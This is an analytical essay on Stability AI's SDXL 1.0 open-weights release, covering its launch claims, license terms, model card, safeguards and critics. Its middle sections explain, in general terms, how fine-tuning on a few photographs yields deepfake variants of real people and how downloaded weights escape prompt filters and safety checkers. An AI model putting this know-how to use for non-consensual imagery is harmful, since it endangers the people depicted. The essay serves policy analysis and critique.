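# Stability AI's SDXL 1.0 launch post of July 2023: the open release, its safety claims and its critics

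## What Stability AI released and what the launch post says

Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 (SDXL 1.0) is an AI model that makes images from written descriptions. The London company Stability AI released it on July 26, 2023, and published its weights, the learned numbers it runs on, so that anyone could download, run and alter it. The launch post, *Announcing SDXL 1.0*, is a product announcement about the model's image quality, size, hardware requirements, customization and availability. It contains no claim that anyone red-teamed the model (deliberately tried to make it produce harmful images), tested its safety or planned the release with misuse in mind.

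That finding rests on a copy of the post stored on September 21, 2025, which agrees with excerpts of a copy stored that April. Neither copy dates from July 2023, so the post may have been edited before they were stored, but coverage from launch week makes a later deletion unlikely. *Check out the brand-new SDXL 1.0 and its capabilities* (Demirkol, 2023) quoted two long passages the day after the launch, one on photorealism and one on fine-tuning, and both match the 2025 copy word for word. Geeky Gadgets (2023) paraphrased the post that same week, from the opening boast to the license line and contact details, and included nothing on safety. Both outlets could have left out a short safety passage, but there is no sign that one existed.

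### How image generators and open weights work

Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US Congress two months before the launch, describes how such a model learns. Training software goes through pairs of captions and images until the model has learned what "fur" looks like on a dog, or "ripples" on water. SDXL is a latent diffusion model. In training, the software adds noise to images and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text prompt. All of this happens on a compressed, or "latent", version of the picture, which a final component expands into pixels. Working on the compressed version saves a great deal of computation, which is why a gaming computer can run the model.

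Many people use image generators only as a hosted service, where the company runs the model on its own servers and so can refuse a prompt or block the resulting image. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, compared the first Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E and saw one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing." Someone who has the weights can work offline, remove any filter that came with the code and continue training the model, and the developer cannot take them back.

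Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A user gathers pictures of a style, an object or a person, and the training software adjusts the model until it can reproduce that subject on request. Adjusting all the weights produces a new full-size file, called a checkpoint. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computing power because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Where a layer of the model holds a table of numbers W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows hold 16,000 between them. The result is a small add-on file that people can swap and load on top of the base model.

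Critics of open image models often use two abbreviations. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and "AI CSAM" is CSAM made or edited with AI. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery, which here means sexual images of real people made without their consent.

### From Stable Diffusion to SDXL 1.0

The original Stable Diffusion went first to researchers in August 2022, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had led the work, and the model already ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory. The public release followed on August 22, a date Stability AI later marked in *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*. Runway released version 1.5 in October with computing support from Stability AI, and Stability AI itself released versions 2.0 and 2.1 before the end of the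 year.

SDXL took longer to reach an open release. On April 13, 2023, the company opened a beta version on its hosted services only. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion XL Beta Available for API Customers and DreamStudio Users* promised that an open-source release would follow. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI debuts next-gen photorealistic image generation model* (2023) put that release "in the coming days", but it took more than three months. In June, Stability AI offered the weights of SDXL 0.9 under a non-commercial license to researchers who applied with an academic email address. Stability AI said this stage was meant to collect feedback and refine the model. Anyone else could use 0.9 through Clipdrop, the company's consumer website.

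SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that day that the full release coincided with a conference held by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The hosted versions went live before the weights. In a Reddit thread started by the user lashman, readers complained that there was nothing to download, and Joe Penna of Stability AI told them the weights would appear at 12:30 p.m. Pacific time.

### The claims in the post

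The launch post starts with image quality. Stability AI called SDXL 1.0 the "world's best open image generation model" and reported "conclusive" results from tests against other models, saying that people preferred its images to those of other open models. It based this on weeks of preference data from its Discord chat server and some external testing. The post doesn't give vote counts, margins or the names of the models that lost, and the claim covers only open models, not closed rivals such as Midjourney. The post mentions no other testing before release. These tests measured which images people preferred, though out of context the phrase "external testing" could easily be mistaken for a safety evaluation.

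The company then claimed that SDXL was the best open model for photorealism and offered "absolute freedom of style", better color and contrast than its predecessor, and a native resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Stable Diffusion 2.0 had worked at 768 by 768 or less. The company also said SDXL could handle things that image models are known for getting wrong, such as hands, legible text and spatial arrangements like a woman in the background chasing a dog in the foreground. In May it had shown Congress a generated hand with nine fingers. The post includes sample images but no measurements for photorealism, hands or text.

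According to the launch post, users could write shorter prompts, without words like "masterpiece", and still get good pictures. The post also says the model can distinguish "The Red Square" in Moscow from a red square.

SDXL 1.0's base model has 3.5 billion parameters (weights), and the whole pipeline has 6.6 billion. The launch post puts this under the heading "The largest open image model", but the sentence below it claims only "one of the largest parameter counts". In the first stage of the pipeline, the base model produces a latent that still contains some noise. In the second, which is optional, another model called the refiner carries out the last denoising steps. The company's paper *SDXL* (2023) attributes most of the growth over earlier versions to a main network three times as large and a second text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. Version 0.9 already had the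 same two-stage design and parameter counts. Version 1.0 mainly added general access, along with further refinement.

Stability AI expected the model to "work effectively" on consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. This matters more for safety than anything else in the hardware section, although the company presented it purely as a convenience. People can run a model that fits on a gaming card at home, where no data center owner controls it and nobody else sees their prompts.

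The launch post says fine-tuning on a user's own data is "easier than ever", with "less need for data wrangling" in making LoRAs and checkpoints. More precise controls over structure and style were in preview. On Reddit, Penna asked users to tell anyone who thought 0.9 made nicer pictures that "1.0 was designed to be easier to finetune."

The post ends by listing ways to get the model: Stability AI's own applications Clipdrop and DreamStudio, its programming interface (API), its Discord server, GitHub for the weights and code, and Amazon's SageMaker and Bedrock services. The post seems to have listed Bedrock prematurely. It says the model "is available" there, but AWS (2023) announced general availability on November 29, four months later. A single sentence after the list names the license, CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M, with a link. The post includes nothing else on what the model is for or what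 users may not do with it. Stability AI left those matters to the license and the model card, a document of uses and limits that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

### Safety in the company's other announcements

Stability AI's earlier launch posts did discuss safety. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, from August 2022, the company said it had been working toward "a safe and ethical release". The post described a safety classifier, switched on by default, that removed unwanted images and whose settings users could adjust. It also asked people to use the model ethically and to read the model card. Three months later, in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company reported that it had filtered adult content out of the training images. The filter removed so many pictures of people that the model became worse at drawing them. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio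 Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company told users that it had listened to them and made the filter less aggressive.

The SDXL announcements of April, June and July 2023 do not mention safety. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3*, from February 2024, returns to the subject with a full paragraph on "safe, responsible AI practices" and "numerous safeguards". When that model's weights came out, 404 Media quoted the company as claiming "extensive internal and external testing" and safeguards against harm. More recently, in *Stable Safety*, the company has claimed to take an "open-first and safety by design approach" with all its models. These statements are about other models or the company's present policy, and none of them appears in the July 2023 post.

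Others have used similar language about the SDXL release. McKay wrote in *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion XL 1.0* on launch day that the company hoped community-oriented development would "lead to responsible progress", and praised "an open yet guided approach". The phrases are McKay's own. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, wrote in *Stable Diffusion* that the July 2023 update aimed to stop the model from generating some of the most objectionable content. Stability AI did not state that aim in the launch post. Common Sense Media also wrote that open release lets anyone remove such protections.

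The omission doesn't show whether Stability AI did any safety work on SDXL 1.0, because a company can test a model thoroughly and not mention it in its marketing.

### The Bedrock press release and fine-tuning on people

On the same day, Stability AI issued a press release about the model's arrival on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent AI models. It also says nothing about safety, misuse or red-teaming, and doesn't even mention the license. Much of it is partnership news, with quotations from Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, and an AWS vice president. It also gives usage figures of more than 35 million images on Clipdrop since the April beta and an average of 20,000 a day on Discord.

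The press release, unlike the blog post, also says that Stability AI was testing a fine-tuning feature with a few partners and planned to release it within weeks. Customers would be able to specialize the model on "specific people, products, and more" with "as few as five images". The Decoder (2023) called this a "built-in fine-tuning feature" in its headline, and Mostaque told VentureBeat the number was five to ten images. The press release does not say whether the people in the pictures would have to agree.

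"Built-in" is misleading, because the fine-tuning feature was part of the company's hosted API, not the downloadable weights. Stability AI would receive the customer's photographs on its own servers and could refuse a job. People could also fine-tune the downloaded weights with other software on their own machines, where the company could not see the photographs or refuse the job.

Fine-tuning was a selling point because, with a handful of pictures, it lets a general image generator depict things missing from its training data, such as a firm's unreleased shoe or an illustrator's private cast of characters. The same procedure works for a private person, such as a classmate, whose face is usually missing from the training data too. A model fine-tuned on one identifiable person is a deepfake model variant, and whoever holds the file can put that person into any scene the model can generate,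 including a sexual one.

Fine-tuning can also restore what a developer has removed. The Decoder reported in 2022 that when users protested against the adult-content filter in version 2.0, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model with such content themselves. Mostaque added that no critic had explained why it would make sense to publish a model containing both sexual material and images of children. That objection is a good reason to filter the training data, but by pointing users to fine-tuning, Mostaque conceded that they can undo the filtering once the weights are public.

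Stability AI's general answer was that responsibility lies with the user. It told Congress that, as with paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, "the user ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material". This is true of SDXL 1.0 in that the user has to choose the five photographs, but the company decided how easy the rest would be, and it advertised that ease in July 2023.

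## The license and the model card: what users may do with SDXL 1.0

Stability AI's May 2023 statement to Congress left responsibility with the user, but a footnote added that the company's license "prohibits unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use of Stable Diffusion." Users therefore decide what to do with the model, within limits they have agreed to. SDXL 1.0 came out two months later under a license of the same family.

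### The terms

Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023) is dated July 26, the day of the launch, and the file's history on Hugging Face (2023) shows no edits in the following year. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, a kind of license that lets people copy and change a model but forbids particular uses. The "M" means the license covers a model rather than source code or an application.

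The license gives every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy the model, sublicense it and distribute it, modified or not. It explicitly permits fine-tuning. Because the right is irrevocable, Stability AI can't withdraw the model just because it regrets the release or has since built a safer one. The license is less clear about what happens to users who break its rules. The grant is "subject to the terms and conditions of this License", but no clause ends the copyright permission after a breach, so a court would have to decide whether the offender still had it.

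In exchange, the user accepts the eleven use restrictions in Attachment A. Some of them, such as the bans on giving medical advice and on predicting who will commit fraud, suit a chatbot better than an image generator. The ones that matter for abusive pictures forbid:

- any use that breaks an applicable law
- "exploiting, harming or attempting to exploit or harm minors in any way"
- verifiably false content made "with the purpose of harming others"
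- personal identifiable information "that can be used to harm an individual"
- defaming, disparaging or harassing people

Anyone who shares the model or a modified version, or hosts it for others, must include these bans in their own terms as "an enforceable provision". They must also give recipients a copy of the license, tell them about the bans and mark any files they changed. Beyond that they can choose their own terms. This is meant to keep the bans in force for people who get the model from someone other than Stability AI, even after several rounds of fine-tuning.

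Stability AI claims no rights in the pictures users generate. The license makes the user "accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses", which writes the company's position before Congress into the contract. The model comes "as is", and unless the law requires otherwise, no contributor is liable "to You" for damages. That wording protects Stability AI against claims by its own users. Someone depicted in another person's deepfake never accepted the license, so it is hard to see how the clause could bar their claim.

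Stability AI also reserves the right to restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that violates the license. It can close accounts on its own servers, but it has no technical means of restricting a copy on a gaming computer, because the model works offline.

### Whether the bans reach sexual deepfakes

Attachment A of the license clearly prohibits child sexual abuse material (CSAM), under both its clause on minors and its clause on unlawful use. It doesn't mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual content or consent, so readers have to infer from its other clauses whether it prohibits NCII of adults.

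Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that the licenses of open image models almost universally prohibit non-consensual intimate images. They cite the Stable Diffusion 2 license, whose bans Stability AI reused for SDXL, and point to its clauses on harassment, on false content meant to harm, and on exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group. The first two fit the typical case, in which someone posts a fake nude of a former partner. The third fits less well, since it requires a group defined by something like age or disability and an attempt to distort its members' behavior. The license's clause on unlawful use also applies where such images are illegal, so what the license forbids depends on the country and the year.

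A harder case is someone who makes sexual pictures of a colleague and keeps them, without the colleague ever finding out and with no wish to harm anyone. The terms "harass" and "the purpose of harming others" hardly fit. The ban on personal information fits best, because it covers generating as well as sharing and requires only that the information could be used to harm. But lawyers could argue either way about whether an invented nude is "personal identifiable information". In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) catalogued 22 clauses from seven licenses. One of them would have settled the matter, because it forbids synthesizing or modifying a real person's appearance or voice without that person's informed consent, but Attachment A has no similar clause.

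### What changed between versions

The eleven bans are the same in the August 2022, November 2022 and July 2023 versions of the license, but the terms on updates changed in an important way. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the first public Stable Diffusion, reserved the developers' right to update the model electronically and to modify its output through updates, and it required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." The November 24 text, which the license catalog ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces as *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*, drops these terms and keeps only the right to restrict use that violates the license. Stability AI kept that shorter paragraph in the SDXL 1.0 license.

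The old duty was the only license term that could have moved users toward a safer model. Read literally, it might have required someone running an early version of Stable Diffusion to try a later release trained on filtered data. Nobody could have checked whether users complied, and an illustrator who depends on a model has good reason not to want its output changed remotely. Still, without that duty, users can keep using the July 2023 SDXL weights indefinitely, whatever Stability AI releases later.

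### The model card

Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* describes the model as "intended for research purposes only." Its list of "possible research areas and tasks" includes research on generative models and probing their biases, but also making artworks, use in design, and "applications in educational or creative tools." If these creative and educational uses count as research, the restriction excludes very little.

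The card then lists only one excluded use, generating factual depictions of people or events. According to the card, this is out of scope "for the abilities of this model" because Stability AI had not trained it to depict them accurately. The exclusion describes a weakness of the model and doesn't forbid anything. It also seems inconsistent with the press release of the same day, which advertised fine-tuning on "specific people".

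The "research purposes only" sentence in the SDXL 1.0 model card was probably boilerplate. The same sentence appears in a copy of the Stable Diffusion 2 card on Hugging Face, where a note says the section on misuse came from the card for DALL-E Mini, another image generator. The version 2.1 card in Microsoft's Azure catalog still had a section headed "Misuse and Malicious Use", which named demeaning portrayals of people, impersonating individuals without their consent, and showing sexual content to people who had not agreed to see it. For SDXL 1.0, Stability AI kept the research sentence, although its own commercial offering contradicted it, and dropped the list of misuses, which would have been more informative to users.

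The license and the model card conflict on commercial use. The license defines its user as someone using the model "for whichever purpose and in any field of use". McDuff and colleagues explain that the "OpenRAIL" name is meant for licenses without limits such as "research only". The launch post offered the model to businesses through Amazon and through Stability AI's API.

The model card has little legal force over users. The license's only link to it is a sentence in the preamble, which describes the license as "informed by the model card". None of the operative terms mentions the card, and none of the eleven bans limits use to research, so a company does not breach the license by selling SDXL pictures. A judge might consult the card to interpret a vague word in Attachment A, or treat it as evidence of what Stability AI had warned users about. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*,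 Esser's change record for the first Stable Diffusion, shows what appear to be that model's terms before August 2022. Those terms were stronger, because they forbade users to distribute content described in its model card's misuse section. The same wording would add nothing for SDXL 1.0, whose card has no misuse section.

The model card is blunter about SDXL's limitations than the launch post. According to the card, the model "cannot render legible text", which as written contradicts the post's inclusion of text among the difficult things SDXL can generate. The statements about photorealism are compatible, since a model may be the best open one and still fall short of perfect photorealism, as the card says SDXL does. The post also promotes SDXL's handling of spatial arrangements, while the card says the model struggles with a red cube on top of a blue sphere. The card adds that faces "may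 not be generated properly", but this limitation offers little protection to the target of a deepfake, because fine-tuning on a person's photographs is meant to get that person's face right.

### A worked example

Suppose a man uses twenty photographs of an adult colleague from social media to train a LoRA for SDXL 1.0 at home. He uploads the file to a model-sharing site and labels it with the MIT license, a standard software license that has no use restrictions. A stranger downloads it, makes a sexual picture of the colleague and posts it.

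The training probably doesn't breach the license, which permits fine-tuning and has no rule about whose photographs are used. It would be a breach only if the man were breaking a law, such as a privacy law, or already harassing the colleague, and nobody else knows what is on his computer.

He does break the license when he uploads the LoRA. It almost certainly counts as one of the "Derivatives of the Model", which include all modifications of the model and works based on it, and the MIT license he chose does not pass on the bans. Anyone can see this by comparing the two licenses. If he had uploaded the same file with the right license and notices, he would have met the duty to pass on the bans. Stability AI would then have to argue that the file itself spreads harmful personal information, or that he published it to harass.

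Attachment A forbids pictures like the stranger's, but the stranger saw only the MIT label and may never have agreed to Attachment A. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of use bind, at most, the parties who deal with the company. Stability AI could instead argue that using the weights outside the license infringes copyright, but it would need a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think it likely has none, because an automated process produces the weights and they are functional, more like a procedure than a work of authorship.

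It is unclear whether the colleague could enforce the license. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell considered almost the same case in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) and answered, "I don't know." He was writing about the original license, but Stability AI kept the relevant wording. It requires people who share a model to make the bans enforceable, but doesn't clearly require them to enforce anything, and it leaves open whether a victim may sue. The colleague would do better to ask the site to remove the file and to rely on whatever laws against harassment or intimate-image abuse apply.

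Stability AI would learn of all this only if somebody reported it. On its safety page, the company gives an email address for reports of misuse and says it may warn users or suspend their accounts, but the man in the example needs no account. The company's later *Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't clearly help either. It covers people who run the company's weights themselves, but the licenses it names for this are the newer research, community and enterprise ones, and the sanction is loss of access to the company's products.

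### The dispute over use restrictions

Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued for such licenses in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). They wanted "legally enforceable" limits on use to complement legislation. In their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues added that legislation is slow and that developers often know the weaknesses of their own models. They argued that without a ready-made license, a small team often has to choose between releasing a model with no conditions and not releasing it. Mitchell criticizes the drafting but accepts that a credible legal threat deters people who can be found and held to account. For SDXL 1.0, those are companies and hosting sites more than anonymous users.

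Many developers adopted RAIL licenses. McDuff and colleagues found them on 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. They were most common among text-to-image models, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion's example. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share had fallen to 12.1% by May 2025. The number of models with RAIL licenses still rose, because the total number of licensed models had grown to almost 650,000, though the two papers may have counted slightly differently.

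Open-source advocates object to the license's use restrictions even if they work. One of the four freedoms of free software is to run a program for any purpose, and Attachment A prohibits some purposes. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a webinar with three of the RAIL authors, includes a suggestion to call such models "responsible source" instead. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* likewise places RAIL terms among those that fall short of open-source standards. In a statement that Slashdot quoted in April 2026, the Free Software Foundation also complained that RAIL licenses don't require developers to release the training data and source code that users need to control their own computing. By these standards, Stability AI was wrong to promise an "open-source" SDXL in April 2023, and the July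 post's "open model" was the better description.

The more damaging evidence is that developers often drop such restrictions when they reuse models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked licenses across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive license, as the man in the example did. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found the same drift toward permissive terms from one generation of models to the next, and concluded that pressure toward openness outweighs "the specter of legal enforcement". Both studies cover the whole ecosystem, so the rate for SDXL's descendants could be higher or lower.

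Even an intact label doesn't show what people do with a model. McDuff and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that tools for tracking this are "severely lacking". Software scanners can detect that a project contains licensed code, but they are much worse at detecting how someone uses it. McDuff and colleagues hope for watermarks, model fingerprints and a public channel for reporting violations. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises rights holders to add separate contracts or gated access, where people must apply before they can download. Stability AI had gated access to SDXL 0.9 in this way but removed the requirement for version 1.0.

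Stability AI is not known to have enforced this license. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, although they considered non-consensual intimate imagery made with Stable Diffusion a perfect test case. The closest example they found was Meta's attempt to have copies of its Llama language model taken down, which Meta eventually gave up as the copies multiplied. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court. Stability AI nevertheless cited its licenses as a safeguard in a March 2024 comment to a US government agency, alongside filtered training data and model cards.

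Public authorities have acted against misuse without relying on the license. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's business code to sue the operators of websites that made nonconsensual intimate images with modified open models. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, with legislatures deciding which uses of AI to forbid.

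## Safeguards, testing and the case for open release

Joe Penna, Stability AI's head of applied machine learning and one of the research paper's eight authors, described the technical safeguards for SDXL 1.0 in an interview with TechCrunch, not in the launch post. According to CXOToday's *Stability AI’s Text-to-Image Model*, Penna did not dispute that people could use the model for non-consensual deepfakes, and accepted that it had biases. He said the company had filtered "unsafe imagery" out of the training data and added warnings about problematic prompts. Basheer (2023), in *Stability AI’s Stable Diffusion XL 1.0*, lists a third measure, blocking problematic terms "in the tool", without naming Penna.

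These claims are modest, and some coverage exaggerated them. According to a picture caption in Basheer's article, Stability AI "will ensure" nobody uses the model for nonconsensual deepfakes. No company could ensure that for a model people run offline, and none of the launch reports quotes Penna promising it. The statement in PetaPixel's *Stability AI Releases Powerful New Image Generator Stable Diffusion XL* (2023) is vaguer: "We are constantly improving the safety functionality of Stable Diffusion".

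### Which safeguards survive a download

Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the effect of the filtering. Warnings and blocked terms need separate software that checks the prompt before it reaches the model. The weights contain no list of forbidden words, and the text encoders turn any prompt into numbers.

Stability AI (2023) made the same distinction in a May 2023 letter to a US Senate subcommittee, writing that it filtered training data for the versions of Stable Diffusion it had developed alone, and filtered users' content in its "hosted applications or services". Its current safety page also separates the two and describes prompt filters as part of the hosted services. "The tool" in Basheer's article therefore almost certainly means a service such as Clipdrop or DreamStudio. A user who types a forbidden term there may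 get a warning or a refusal, but a copy of SDXL run at home will generate whatever the model can draw.

The software recommended for home use doesn't fill the gap. The SDXL model card points users to Diffusers, a free software library from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's documentation page *Stable Diffusion XL* lists the pipeline's parts, but they don't include a safety checker like the one in the first Stable Diffusion. Users could switch that checker off, so its absence matters little against a determined abuser, but it matters more for a teenager who would have left it on, or a teacher who gets an explicit picture without asking for one.

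The software can add an invisible watermark, a pattern of small pixel changes that a detection program can find. Stability AI tells users in the model card to install the package that adds it. According to Hugging Face, the software applies the watermark by default if the package is installed and omits it otherwise. Users in lashman's launch-day Reddit thread noticed that the watermark comes from the accompanying code, not the model, so the makers of other programs can decide whether to include it.

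Even when a watermark is present, it doesn't prevent misuse. It can help a platform label a picture, or help a developer keep generated images out of the next training set, as one of the Reddit users hoped. It does less for the person in a sexual deepfake, who may suffer just as much when everyone knows the picture is fake. In a transparency report covering April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI acknowledged that pictures from its API carry signed metadata identifying them as AI-generated, but that it had not built such marking into its openly released models. It said it had also tried other kinds of watermark and found that they made the pictures worse.

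The training data filter is the only one of these measures that a user of the downloaded weights can't avoid just by choosing different software.

### The precedent of Stable Diffusion 2.0

Version 2.0, released in November 2022, is a useful example of such a filter because Stability AI disclosed what it had filtered and how. The company trained the model on part of LAION-5B, the organization LAION's public collection of billions of captioned web images, after removing adult content with a LAION classifier. The classifier estimates how likely each image is to be sexual, and the developer discards everything above a chosen cutoff. A strict cutoff also removes beach photographs and portraits, while a lenient one leaves in some pornography.

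Emad Mostaque explained the reason on Discord, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual content.) Image models can combine things they have learned separately, which is how they draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. A model that has learned what children look like and what pornography looks like might combine those too. Openness matters to the argument because a company that hosts a model could try to catch the combination in the prompt or the finished picture, but one that releases the weights has to remove one of the two kinds of image from the training data.

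Many users objected, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported accusations of censorship. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to crowdfund models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. The argument has some merit, since painters and medical illustrators have good reasons to depict naked bodies. But an image model, unlike a brush, lets someone without artistic skill make a convincing fake photograph of a neighbor.

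Version 2.1, with its looser filter, followed within weeks. Stability AI made it by training version 2.0 further on the less strictly filtered data. Users could apply the same general method to restore what the filter had removed. Mostaque acknowledged to users that removing content from a trained model is difficult and that adding it is much easier.

Users also found that version 2.0 was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating living artists, and many assumed that the company had filtered those out too. Mostaque said it hadn't. The change came from a switch of text encoder, from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, an alternative trained on LAION data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote. SDXL uses both an OpenCLIP encoder and the CLIP model from version 1.5. This may have restored some of the ability to draw famous people by name, but that ability also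 depends on the training pictures, and the company's researchers reported no test of it. The encoder hardly matters for images of private people, because an abuser would use fine-tuning to make them.

Outsiders don't know how strictly Stability AI filtered the training data for SDXL. *SDXL* describes the data only as "an internal dataset" and discloses little about the images beyond their dimensions, such as that 39% were smaller than 256 pixels on at least one side. The model card has nothing on training data. In the card for version 2.1, Stability AI had named LAION-5B as the source, acknowledged that it "contains adult, violent and sexual content", and named the filter it had used as a partial remedy. Outsiders can check the images SDXL generates, but not whether Penna's filter was as strict as the one in 2.0, as loose as the one in 2.1, or something else. After the earlier backlash, the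 company had a commercial reason to be lenient. On launch day, one Reddit user said the most important question was whether the new model was "censored".

### What the company measured

Stability AI's published tests of SDXL measured whether people liked the images and whether they matched the prompts. In the main study in *SDXL*, the researchers showed users images from four models and asked them to pick a favorite.

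| Model | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.44% |
| SDXL base model | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

If the users had chosen at random, each model would have received about 25%. The two SDXL versions together received 85%, a large improvement over the earlier models. Version 1.5 came third, slightly ahead of the newer version 2.1. The gap is small and the study doesn't explain it, but it fits complaints that filtering had harmed the 2.x models.

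The second study compared SDXL 0.9, the research preview, with version 5.1 of the closed generator Midjourney. The researchers drew prompts at random from PartiPrompts, a public list sorted by subject and difficulty, and generated four images per prompt with each model. Workers hired through Amazon voted on which images followed the prompt better, and SDXL won 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons. With so many votes, chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead, though votes on the same few prompts are not independent. The workers were not judging how attractive the images were. Midjourney had also released version 5.2 by the time the paper came out.

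SDXL did poorly on one automatic measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. On 10,000 captioned images, it had the highest, and therefore worst, FID of the three Stable Diffusion generations tested. The researchers reported this result and argued, citing earlier work, that FID tracks human taste poorly. For SDXL 1.0 itself, Penna wrote on Reddit that the company had collected hundreds of thousands of blind votes, randomizing which side each picture appeared on.

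So the company had the money and skill for careful evaluation, but it reported no comparable work on harm. The paper's section on limitations covers malformed hands, unreadable text and colors that spread from one object to another. It also warns that large training sets can introduce "social and racial biases" which the model may worsen, but it does not measure them. Common Sense Media, writing about Stable Diffusion in general, was more concerned and warned that repeated exposure to biased pictures can distort how children see other people. Neither the paper nor the model card describes any attempt to make SDXL produce sexual or abusive images, any count of how often it produced them, or any test of fine-tuning it on a real person's face.

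### Red-teaming and later pledges

There is no publicly known red-teaming of SDXL before its release, by Stability AI or anyone else. The company may have done some privately. The academics who received SDXL 0.9 in June could also have looked for misuse, but Stability AI is not known to have published any findings about misuse from that stage.

Before the launch, Stability AI came closest to a commitment in its May letter to the Senate, where it noted that the White House had announced the company's participation in "community-led testing" of large AI models. The letter doesn't connect this exercise with SDXL, and participation in a future event isn't evidence that a particular model was tested there. In September 2023, about seven weeks after the launch made the SDXL weights publicly available, Stability AI joined the White House's voluntary commitments, under which companies promised internal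 and external security testing before release.

Firm evidence of red-teaming comes later still, in Stability AI's transparency report for 2024–25, which describes tests by the company's staff and outside experts. The company says it stress-tested all of its generative models for the ability to produce CSAM. The testers used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in, presumably because generating CSAM would be a crime, and found problems in none of the models. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not get it to generate CSAM. The company says that when tests do find a harmful ability, it trains the model further to remove it.

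This is much more than the company reported for SDXL, and the police unit's involvement makes it more credible. The percentages are still hard to interpret without the number of prompts, the pass mark or a list of the models. If the models include SDXL, the test came at least eight months after the public got the weights. A clean result on the original weights also doesn't show what people can do after fine-tuning them. Testing fine-tuned versions matters more for an open model, because the people most likely to abuse it are also willing to modify it. Stability AI pledges in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to assess models before hosting them, for instance by red-teaming, but that covers a different setting, in which the company keeps control.

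### Does openness make a model safer?

Stability AI defended publishing the weights on safety grounds. *SDXL* says that closed models make it hard to assess biases and limitations "in an impartial and objective way", and that such assessment is crucial for "responsible and ethical deployment". The company told the Senate that researchers and public authorities can audit an open model's performance, anticipate risks and develop new safeguards, whereas with a closed model "risk management may depend on trust in the developer."

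This argument works fairly well for bias. A sociologist can download SDXL, generate 10,000 pictures of nurses and judges, and publish the settings. A colleague can repeat the experiment years later on identical weights, whereas a hosted model may have changed or disappeared. Closed models can also be harder to test in bulk. The SDXL paper reports only preliminary tests against Midjourney 5.2 because generating many pictures through that product was so laborious. But it also reports a large comparison with Midjourney 5.1, so outsiders can learn a good deal about a closed model from its output.

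The secrecy about SDXL's training data weakens the argument. In the same letter, Stability AI asked the senators to promote open datasets as well as open models, because people can examine open data for "quality, fairness, and bias". Two months later it released SDXL, which was trained on an internal dataset. The sociologist can therefore test whether the model draws most judges as white men, but can't trace any such pattern to the training images. The public also had to trust the developer about the filtering of unsafe images.

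Scrutiny also doesn't require giving the weights to everyone. Stability AI had already given the SDXL 0.9 weights to academics who applied, and it could have extended that stage to journalists, auditors and child-safety groups. Defenders of open release can answer that a company shouldn't choose its own examiners, and that gated access shuts out hobbyists and small firms. Stability AI's letter added that a bank, for example, can adapt an open model without sending customers' data to an outside supplier, and that buyers don't have to depend on a handful of large companies. These are real advantages, but they are separate from safety, and abusers can also run an open model without an outside supplier seeing what they do.

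### A release that nobody can recall

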